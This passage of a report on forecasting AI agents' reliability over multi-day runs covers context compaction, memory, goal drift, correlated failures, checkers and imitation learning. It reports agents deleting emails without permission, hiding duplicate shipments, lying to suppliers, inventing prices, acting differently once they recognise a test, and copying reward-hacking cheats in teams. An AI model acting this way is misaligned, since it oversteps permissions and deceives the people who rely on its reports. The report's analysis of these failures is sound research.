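If natural contaminations are too rare to estimate recovery well, the evaluator can plant some. The company could pause a clean episode after 30 minutes, save it, and continue two copies, one unchanged and one with a mistake taken from the agent's own logs. Both copies face the same remaining work, so difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The time until the agent repairs the mistake gives the recovery rate. If the altered copy also makes more new, unrelated mistakes, the agent is self-conditioning, and the entry rate should be set higher after an error.

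Suppose the company labels all 36,000 steps of its 300 episodes (these figures are also invented). It finds 35,000 clean steps with 350 contaminations, an entry rate of 0.01. In the 1,000 contaminated steps, the agent recovers 343 times and fails 3 times, giving a recovery rate of 0.343 and a failure rate of 0.003. The three-state model predicts 48% survival over the 72-hour migration, the same as the compounding-error model, because most contaminations last only about three steps and a one-hour episode is long enough to show their effect.

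The remaining 4 contaminations were still there when their episodes ended. Under the model, the agent would soon have repaired nearly all of them, as it did the others. If they are misread dates that no later step would reveal, and each would eventually ruin the migration, then 7 of the 300 episodes contained a fatal error and the forecast drops to 18%. The company would probably learn more by continuing those 4 episodes for several more hours than by running a hundred new ones.

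## Finding failures that only long runs produce

Some failures cannot happen in a one-hour episode. Suppose the migration agent's login to the old database expires after 24 hours. It cannot expire during any of the company's 300 episodes, and running 3,000 more would not change that, so no curve fitted to the results can include this risk. The company has to look for such causes one at a time, by asking what will be different on Sunday about the agent and the systems it works with.

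### When the context fills up

A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When a run nears this limit, usually at 90% to 95% of the window, the control software prompts the model to summarise the work so far, then replaces the history with the summary. This is called context compaction. The software described in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original assignment, the summary, and the latest action with its result. Other software drops the assignment too, so the agent's rules remain in context only if the summary includes them.

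Suppose the migration uses 2,000 tokens a step, or 240,000 an hour, and the context window holds a million. The agent would reach 90% of the window after 3 hours 45 minutes and go through about 19 compactions in 72 hours, but none of the 300 episodes would include a compaction.

Compaction seems to do little harm to task completion in recent models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on long programming and research tasks. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The samples are small, with two runs per task and setting.

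Compaction preserves rules less well. One of the benchmarks asks agents to rebuild a program without copying it, using the internet, or deriving their version from the original. On average, about one of these three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. An agent can reread its files to recover lost details of the work, but the rules existed only in the context. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

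The losses slow down, though. If each summary had a one-in-three chance of dropping each remaining rule, fewer than 2% of rules would survive ten summaries, but about a third did. Some rules are probably much easier to lose than others, so assuming that every summary loses the same share of rules as the first would be too pessimistic.

An agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily break it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for permission before acting. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. The agent therefore broke the rule in 37% of the sessions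 that lost it and 8% of those that kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13 but did not eliminate them. That may be because a summary can also change the task. One summary, for example, changed it from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

In a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. This figure may underestimate how many they would keep in real work, because the researchers made many of the long histories by joining unrelated conversations, and a summary could reasonably treat an instruction from an earlier conversation as obsolete. But no method kept more than 28.6% of constraints taken from real software issues, in coding runs that were not joined in this way. Storing the constraints separately and attaching them to each summary kept over 90% in the controlled tests.

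A rule can also lose influence as the conversation grows, even while it is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this fading from deletion by compaction. An engineer can tell that a rule was deleted by reading the summary, but can detect fading only by observing what the agent does.

### Errors stored in memory

Many agents keep notes in files or a database, and these notes survive compaction even when they are wrong or harmful. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7, while running a simulated vending-machine business, wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. An agent can later follow such a policy without repeating the reasoning that produced it.

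Restoring a saved state doesn't always help. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the cause was a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

Giving agents a memory does not reliably help on long tasks either. Khanal and colleagues found that, for all ten models, control software with added memory either lowered partial-credit scores on long tasks or left them unchanged. This may be because the notes were bad or because writing and reading them takes up steps. An episode that begins with empty notes can test whether the agent writes good ones, but it hardly tests how the agent does when it relies on notes from two days earlier.

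### Drift from the original goal

An agent drifts when it gradually starts to pursue something other than the goal it was given. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) showed that agents could drift over long contexts when researchers deliberately pressured them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models, whose goal was to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. The models mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when the researchers started them from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift.

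A test that starts from a clean context would therefore have made these models look safe. The result matters most to a company that uses a cheap model for routine work and has a stronger one take over when something goes wrong. It doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary work, because the researchers created the pressure and chose the histories.

### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a long job made up of easy steps. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and has the machine refilled. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually takes about 25 million tokens and 5 to 10 hours of real time. Each model did five runs.

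Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average of $2,218, while a person who tried the job once finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

Many of the breakdowns began with the same mistake. The agent saw that the expected delivery date had come, assumed the goods had arrived, tried to restock too early and got an error. One Claude run then declared the business closed and, when the simulation kept charging the daily fee, reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini run started typing out its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. The meltdown measure of Khanal and colleagues would not detect this, since it relies on varied tool use. A Gemini 2.0 Flash run gave up, then recovered more than 800 messages later after noticing the date on an email.

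Backlund and Petersson doubt that full memory explains the breakdowns, because the day a model's sales stopped was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its memory filled up. That correlation is between averages for nine models, so it is weak evidence about what happens within a run. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

Some of these failures happened early. Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days, and the fatal mistake came with an early delivery. A short episode that included one delivery could have revealed it.

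The best current models no longer break down like this. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the job to a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and suppliers that go out of business. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, and the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of deterioration. They still earn much less than the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

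Money is also a poor measure of harm. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but Andon Labs found that it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented a supplier's prices as early as day 6 of one run, so a test of one simulated week could have revealed this behavior.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in a simulation of running a vending machine for a year. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that the model knew it was in a test, remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper, and suspected that a supplier's collapse was a trap. It placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices. A long simulation can give a misleading forecast if the agent behaves differently once it recognises the test.

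### Whether longer runs fail less consistently

The large differences between runs of one model raise the question of whether agents fail in a more scattered way as they work for longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

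Suppose a program has to pass two software tests, A and B. One agent always fails A and passes B, so its incoherence is 0. Another fails A in half its runs and B in the other half, so its incoherence is 50%. Both agents fail the task every time, so an agent with incoherent errors won't necessarily succeed by trying again.

On science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain the pattern by itself. Among runs on the same question or coding task, however, the longer half was still much more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Differences between tasks can't explain that gap, but some runs may have been long because they had already gone wrong.

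Larger models were not reliably less incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, they were less incoherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

These results don't show that longer runs fail more often. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while failures become rarer. The tasks were also short, and the models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old. If the pattern extends to runs of several days, the company would learn little from one full rehearsal about how the real migration might fail.

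### Systems that change, expire or go down

The agent also depends on things it doesn't control, such as suppliers that can close and files that other people can change. These risks grow with clock time, as does the risk of an expired password.

Short tests can easily miss outages. Suppose the model provider has a serious outage once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of an outage during the 72-hour migration is then about 7%, but 300 hours of testing have only about a 26% chance of including one. Testers may also discard and rerun an interrupted episode, which is sensible for measuring the model's ability but removes the outage from the data.

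Infrastructure failures can be hard to spot in logs. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them (45%), the provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the control software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. Human annotators had usually blamed another agent. Because the sample included only failed runs, the 45% doesn't measure how often runs fail this way.

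Restarting an agent from a saved state can cause new damage, because the agent may repeat something it had already done, such as making a payment or copying customer records during a migration. Ordinary software can recognise a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent writes the request again, perhaps in different words, so the identifier may no longer match.

### Early-life, random and wear-out failures

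Reliability engineers often divide failures by when they occur. Early-life failures come from defects present at the start (a Weibull shape κ below 1), random failures are equally likely at any age (κ = 1), and wear-out failures become more likely with age (κ above 1). Together they make the hazard rate follow a "bathtub curve", high at both ends and flat in the middle.

In agents, misunderstood assignments and missing permissions resemble early-life failures, provider outages are roughly random, and crowded memory resembles wear. Testing 300 agents for one hour each is equivalent to testing one agent for 300 hours only if failures are random. Short episodes work well for finding early-life failures but can't reveal wear.

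Computers don't necessarily fail at a constant rate. In a 2006 study, Bianca Schroeder and Garth Gibson analysed about 23,000 failures over nine years at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The times between failures fitted a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter κ of about 0.7 to 0.8, so another failure was most likely soon after the last one. An agent that has just come back from an outage may therefore face a higher than average risk of another for a while.

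Meta's report on training its Llama 3 language model shows how rare faults add up. During 54 days on up to 16,384 processors, the job had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. This was about one interruption for every six years of processor time, so a month-long test of a single processor would probably have shown none. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because engineers had built software that saved the job's progress and restarted it. For the migration too, the chance of an interruption matters less than the chance that the agent fails to resume correctly.

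### Published multi-day runs

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small, real shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the result as close to success, with some curious failures. A single run like this can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but it can't show how common that failure is.

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that 16 agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in about two weeks. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, with the control software starting a new one whenever an agent finished its last. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted less than three hours. The compiler is therefore better evidence about many short runs that share files than about one long run. Carlini also added tests when he saw the agents make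 mistakes, so the agents had human help, though not in writing the code.

Readers can't calculate a failure rate from success stories because they don't know how many attempts were made. If a laboratory starts ten runs and publishes the only one that works, readers see the same article they would see if all ten had worked. OpenAI's 88-hour mathematics run shows that agents can produce a major result in a few days, but not how often such runs succeed. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many runs the laboratory started, when it gave up on them, and how often people restarted or helped the agents. Vending-Bench is more useful because its averages include the bad runs.

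### Bringing late conditions into short tests

An evaluator can start a short test in the condition that an agent would normally reach only after many hours.

- To test compaction, the evaluator can lower the threshold, as Salle and colleagues did, so that a short episode includes several summaries. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of instructions in one set of tests, far more than summaries of long histories. A very low threshold would therefore make compaction look too safe. It is better to let some runs nearly fill the context, save them, and resume each one several times.
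- To test old memory, the evaluator can load notes from a longer run, including notes with known mistakes. The evaluator can also give the agent another agent's history, as in *Inherited Goal Drift*.
- To test late work, the company can give the agent a half-migrated database. Some of these databases should come from runs that later failed, since otherwise the agent will inherit only tidy work.
- To test interruptions, the company can issue logins that expire after 20 minutes, cut off the model provider, or stop the agent just after it has written to the database. It should then check for missing and duplicated records.

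Each test estimates the chance that a condition ruins the migration if it occurs. The company also needs to know how often the condition will occur in 72 hours, which it can work out from token counts, login settings and the provider's outage records. The table combines the two, using invented results and assuming one brief outage every 100 hours.

| Cause | Expected occurrences in 72 hours | Chance that each one is fatal | Chance of getting through |
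| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary work | 72 hours | 1% | 48% |
| Compaction | 19 | 1% | 83% |
| Expired login | 2 | 5% | 90% |
| Brief provider outage | 0.72 | 10% | 93% |

If the causes are independent and none of the original failures came from an outage, multiplying the values in the last column gives a 34% chance of completing the migration, down from 48%. The causes could also combine. For example, a summary might leave out the instructions for renewing a login that expires hours later, so the company should run some tests in which a login expires after a compaction.

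## Allowing for retries, checkers and parallel agents that fail together

The forecasts so far are for one agent working through one unbroken run. A company would more likely divide its database migration into pieces, check each piece, redo the bad ones and perhaps have several agents work at once. This can make success much more likely, but how much it helps depends on whether the attempts, agents and checkers fail for separate reasons.

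### The arithmetic when failures are independent

Splitting the work among parallel agents does little by itself to change the chance of failure. If the migration consists of 72 one-hour pieces and each has a 1% chance of failure, all of them succeed 48% of the time, whether one agent does them in turn or 72 agents do them at once. Working in parallel shortens the run, though, which leaves less time for an outage or an expired password.

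Retrying helps a great deal if the company can detect a failed attempt and undo its changes to the database. If each attempt fails with probability q, then m independent attempts all fail with probability q^m. For example, if each attempt fails 10% of the time, three independent attempts all fail 0.1% of the time. Retrying each failed piece once cuts the company's failure rate per piece from 1% to 0.01% and raises the forecast chance of success for the weekend from 48% to 99%.

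That forecast assumes the checker catches every failed piece. If it misses a fifth of them, a piece goes wrong when the first attempt fails and the checker misses it (0.2%), or when the checker catches the failure but the retry fails too (0.008%). The forecast drops to 86%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from failures the checker misses, so a third attempt would hardly help.

Without a checker, the company can have several agents do the same piece and take the majority result. If three agents each fail independently with probability q = 10%, at least two fail with probability 3q² − 2q³, or 2.8%. Voting is weaker than perfect checking because it needs two good results out of three instead of one.

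Adding agents raises the risk of a harmful act. If each agent has a 1% chance of leaking customer records in an hour, the chance that at least one of three agents working on the same piece does so in that hour is about 3%.

### A million steps without an error

The strongest case for splitting and voting is a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which took 1,048,575 moves, all of which had to be right. The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so under the compounding-error model it has practically no chance of getting them all right.

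MAKER makes a fresh call to the model for each move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run. If p is 0.999, that chance is 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three, the lead MAKER used. Each additional vote in the lead would allow a task about a thousand times longer.

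Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained a complete procedure for choosing the next move, so the model never had to plan. The model needed only the previous move and the current position of the disks, so every call began with a short context that contained no earlier errors to imitate. Each step had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so ordinary software could count the votes. A proposed move had no effect until the vote was over, so there was never anything to undo.

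Some of the migration has this form, such as converting a million dates from one format to another. Choosing the format does not, because there is no set procedure and two sound plans would rarely match word for word. In the paper's model, the cost of voting also grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote, since attempts that involve many decisions seldom match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested how well models carry out a plan, not how well they devise one. In a smaller experiment, agents also decided how to divide up multiplication problems, and they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

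Even in this uniform puzzle, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. This happened on many more steps when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those answers reduced the problem, but step 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model read a stack of disks from the wrong end. If it had made that mistake more than half the time, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win, and one such step would have ruined the run.

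A short test before the full run had not revealed this. The researchers tried 10,000 random steps twice, and none went wrong both times. But if one error in twenty had a shared cause, a test of that size would contain at most about one such step, while the full puzzle would contain at least fifty.

### The beta-factor method

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together for one shared reason. In nuclear plants, such failures are the main reason that backup systems turn out to be unavailable. The simplest way to allow for them is the beta-factor method, which safety engineers use in the nuclear, rail and process industries. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. (This β is unrelated to the slope in METR's curve.) The chance that m attempts all fail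 is then about

βq + ((1 − β)q)^m.

If each attempt fails 10% of the time and a fifth of those failures are shared by all attempts, three attempts all fail with probability 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2%. If the attempts were independent, the probability would be 0.1%, about twenty times lower. Further attempts barely help, because the result can't fall below the probability of a shared failure, βq, which is 2% here.

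The table applies the method to the company's 72 one-hour pieces, with one retry for each piece that the checker rejects.

| Arrangement | Chance that a piece goes wrong | Success over 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks or retries | 1% | 48% |
| Perfect checker, independent failures | 0.01% | 99% |
| Perfect checker, a fifth of failures shared | 0.21% | 86% |
| Checker misses a fifth, independent failures | 0.21% | 86% |
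| Checker misses a fifth, a fifth of failures shared | 0.37% | 77% |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By that standard, three copies of an agent belong in one group even if they run on different machines, since they share a model, instructions and tools. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapted the method to software in digital control systems.

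### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven programmers at two universities wrote the same program without consulting each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests, then ran on a million random inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were very reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the multi-version method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight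 & Leveson Experiment*.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using 5 agent systems and 3 programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in calculating the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

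Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program that failed 10,469 times accounts for much of that gain, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. Of the groups of three, 68% never failed, while the rest failed an average of about 416 times. So voting protected against one unusually bad program but did little when two of the three shared a mistake. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

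Voting has also shown limited benefit outside the interceptor program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Voting may therefore help less on long runs, where agents are more likely to meet unusual conditions.

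### How often different models make the same errors

Using models from different companies makes their errors less alike, but they are still far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

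independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, however, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable differences of interpretation.

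In mathematics, where answers are clearer, Josef Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that all of them would miss 2.3%. Chen compared the answers with a key automatically, so a mistake in the key or the comparison would also have made every model look wrong. A company that tests all its agents with one faulty checker would have the same problem.

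Better models may make less independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another, and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

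### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Agents can also fail together because one copies another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The agents had instructions to report any task they couldn't complete and not to write code for particular test inputs, so they could pass that test only by cheating.

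When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a cheating submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A forecast based on agents working alone would badly underestimate cheating in teams. If each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If the tests accept any such cheat and every agent sees it, about two thirds of agents can be expected to cheat in the second round. That average includes teams in which nobody cheated in the first round.

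Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is allowed and gives them a method that works, while a rejected cheat still gives them the method. Warnings worked best when they came early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

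Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These rates don't apply to every agent or task. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. But the experiments show that testing agents separately can miss a failure that appears only when they share their work.

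### Estimating the shared fraction

The company can estimate β by having agents attempt each piece twice. Nogueira and colleagues compare the number of double failures with the number expected by chance, F₁F₂/T, where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of failures in the first and second attempts and T is the number of pieces. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 pieces twice and fail 100 times in each set of attempts. The expected number of double failures by chance is 10. If there are 26, β is about 0.2 under the beta-factor formula.

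How often two attempts fail together doesn't determine how often three or more will. Chen proves that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have different rates of total failure. The 26 double failures could come from shared causes that make every attempt fail, as in the beta-factor model, or from difficulty that varies smoothly across pieces, as in the beta-binomial model of repeat runs. Under the beta-factor model, all attempts fail 2% of the time, whether there are three or ten. Under the beta-binomial model, the rate is 1% for three attempts and only 0.03% for ten.

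A third attempt at the 26 pieces would help to decide between the two explanations. About 20 should fail again if shared causes block every attempt, but only about 10 if the pieces merely vary in difficulty.

The test attempts should share whatever the real ones will share. Two attempts made a week apart would not both fail because of a provider outage that stops every agent at once, and two agents with separate notes could not copy each other's mistakes. The company should therefore also test whole teams with shared notes. To find out whether a different model would help, it can compare pairs of identical agents with pairs that use different models on the same pieces of work.

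The company's 3 failures in 300 episodes are too few for a good estimate of β. Harder pieces would produce more failures, but perhaps a larger fraction of them would be shared than in ordinary work. For extremely low failure rates, testing may never be enough, because even a dangerous rate of shared failures would usually be too low to show up in a test. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software on which lives depend.

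### Why a checker's misses matter most

When an agent fails 1% of pieces, a checker that approves everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the failures. The table compares two less extreme checkers, assuming failures are independent and the company redoes each piece until the checker accepts it.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good pieces rejected | 10% | 1% |
| Failed pieces missed | 5% | 50% |
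| Overall accuracy | 90% | 98.5% |
| Average attempts per piece | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Success over 72 hours | 96% | 69% |

The strict checker is less accurate overall but gives a much better forecast, and it adds about 10% more work. When it raises a false alarm, the company has to make another attempt, but an error that a checker misses stays in the database.

Real checkers miss many failures. Chen and colleagues report that a substantial share of apparent successes on SWE-bench, a standard set of software bugs, reflect weak tests or leaked solutions. Rahman and colleagues tried six language models as judges and found that each either flagged too many good runs or missed real failures. An imperfect checker can still be useful. When a small model that Rahman's team trained picked the best of several runs, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench.

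A second checker helps only with failures that the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both miss a failure as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If one checker misses 10% of failures and the other 5%, both miss 0.5% when they are independent, but 5% when the better checker's misses are all among the other's. In tests on 15 models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, it rose slightly. The company should therefore choose a second checker mainly for its low miss rate, and only then for coming from a different developer.

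The company can detect some shared misses without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, separately. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The company could ask its checkers whether every customer record arrived and, in a separate session, whether any record is missing. This won't expose checkers that consistently give the same wrong answer. The company should therefore also plant known faults in finished pieces, including mistakes from its own agent's logs, and count how many each checker misses and how many both miss.

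## What robots and self-driving cars show about long operation

People have already run robots for whole days and self-driving cars for hundreds of millions of miles. Roboticists also have a theory of how one mistake leads to others, because many robots learn by copying a person and then get into situations the person never faced.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an engineer records an expert doing a task and trains a policy, the program that chooses each action, to predict what the expert did at each moment. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. The policy learns only from states the expert visited, but its own mistakes soon take it to states it wasn't trained on.

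Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured in states the expert visits, and each wrong step costs at most 1. Until its first mistake, the policy is still in familiar states, so the chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in a run of T steps is at most Tε. After that it may be lost, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. Multiplying the two gives

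extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

Doubling the length can therefore quadruple the number of mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it must rely on its own previous prediction. By their formula, a 1% error rate leads on average to about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100. If mistakes didn't carry forward, the averages would be 0.1 in 10 steps and 1 in 100.

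The square applies to the number of wrong steps, not to the chance of making any. An agent that gets one step in 10,000 wrong when no earlier error is affecting it has a 58% chance of at least one error over the migration's 8,640 steps, whether or not it can recover. If it never recovers, it can expect about 0.7 wrong steps in a one-hour episode and 2,850 in the full run, which is almost 4,000 times as many for 72 times the length. If it recovers at once, it can expect 0.9 in the full run. The bound adds nothing to the compounding-error model for a job that a single error ruins, but it matters for estimating how many customer records will be wrong on Monday.

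### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues also showed how to get rid of the square. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the policy act, records the states it gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each of them. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. If ε now stands for the error rate in the policy's own states, the bound becomes

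extra cost ≤ uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to length. When even the expert can't repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

In a racing game whose track floats in space, a policy that copied a human player kept falling off. More laps from the player didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the policy never fell off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copied policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the policy had no example of what to do when it was right next to one.

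### When copying does better, and when it does worse

Plain copying can sometimes avoid error that grows with the square of the run's length, even without an expert to consult during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to what the expert did. They assume that the policy uses the same network at every step and could in principle match the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, if the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, the policy's chance of departing from the expert anywhere in a run depends on the number of demonstrations it was trained on, but not on their length.

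A policy that departs from the expert in 1% of runs has less than a 1% chance of matching 500 demonstrations from start to finish, however long each one is. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step falls as fast as the number of steps rises, and the total loss grows with T instead of T². In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, policies did no worse on longer tasks. The loss grows with T² again if each step has a separate policy, and it can do so if the expert chooses partly at random.

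This result is of limited use to the company because it requires demonstrations as long as the run. It doesn't cover a policy trained only on one-hour demonstrations that then has to work for 72 hours.

Copying is harder when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. A policy choosing between left and right can match the expert exactly, but a copied angle will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. Any policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would copy the expert poorly. When they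 simulated a hard case of this kind, doing nothing eventually performed better than every learned policy.

The proof covers policies that respond smoothly and without much randomness. Robot builders now often use policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or sample from a range of plausible actions. Simchowitz and colleagues found that both methods reduced the error. Demonstrations that cover a wider variety of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and broader demonstrations as remedies for the same problem.

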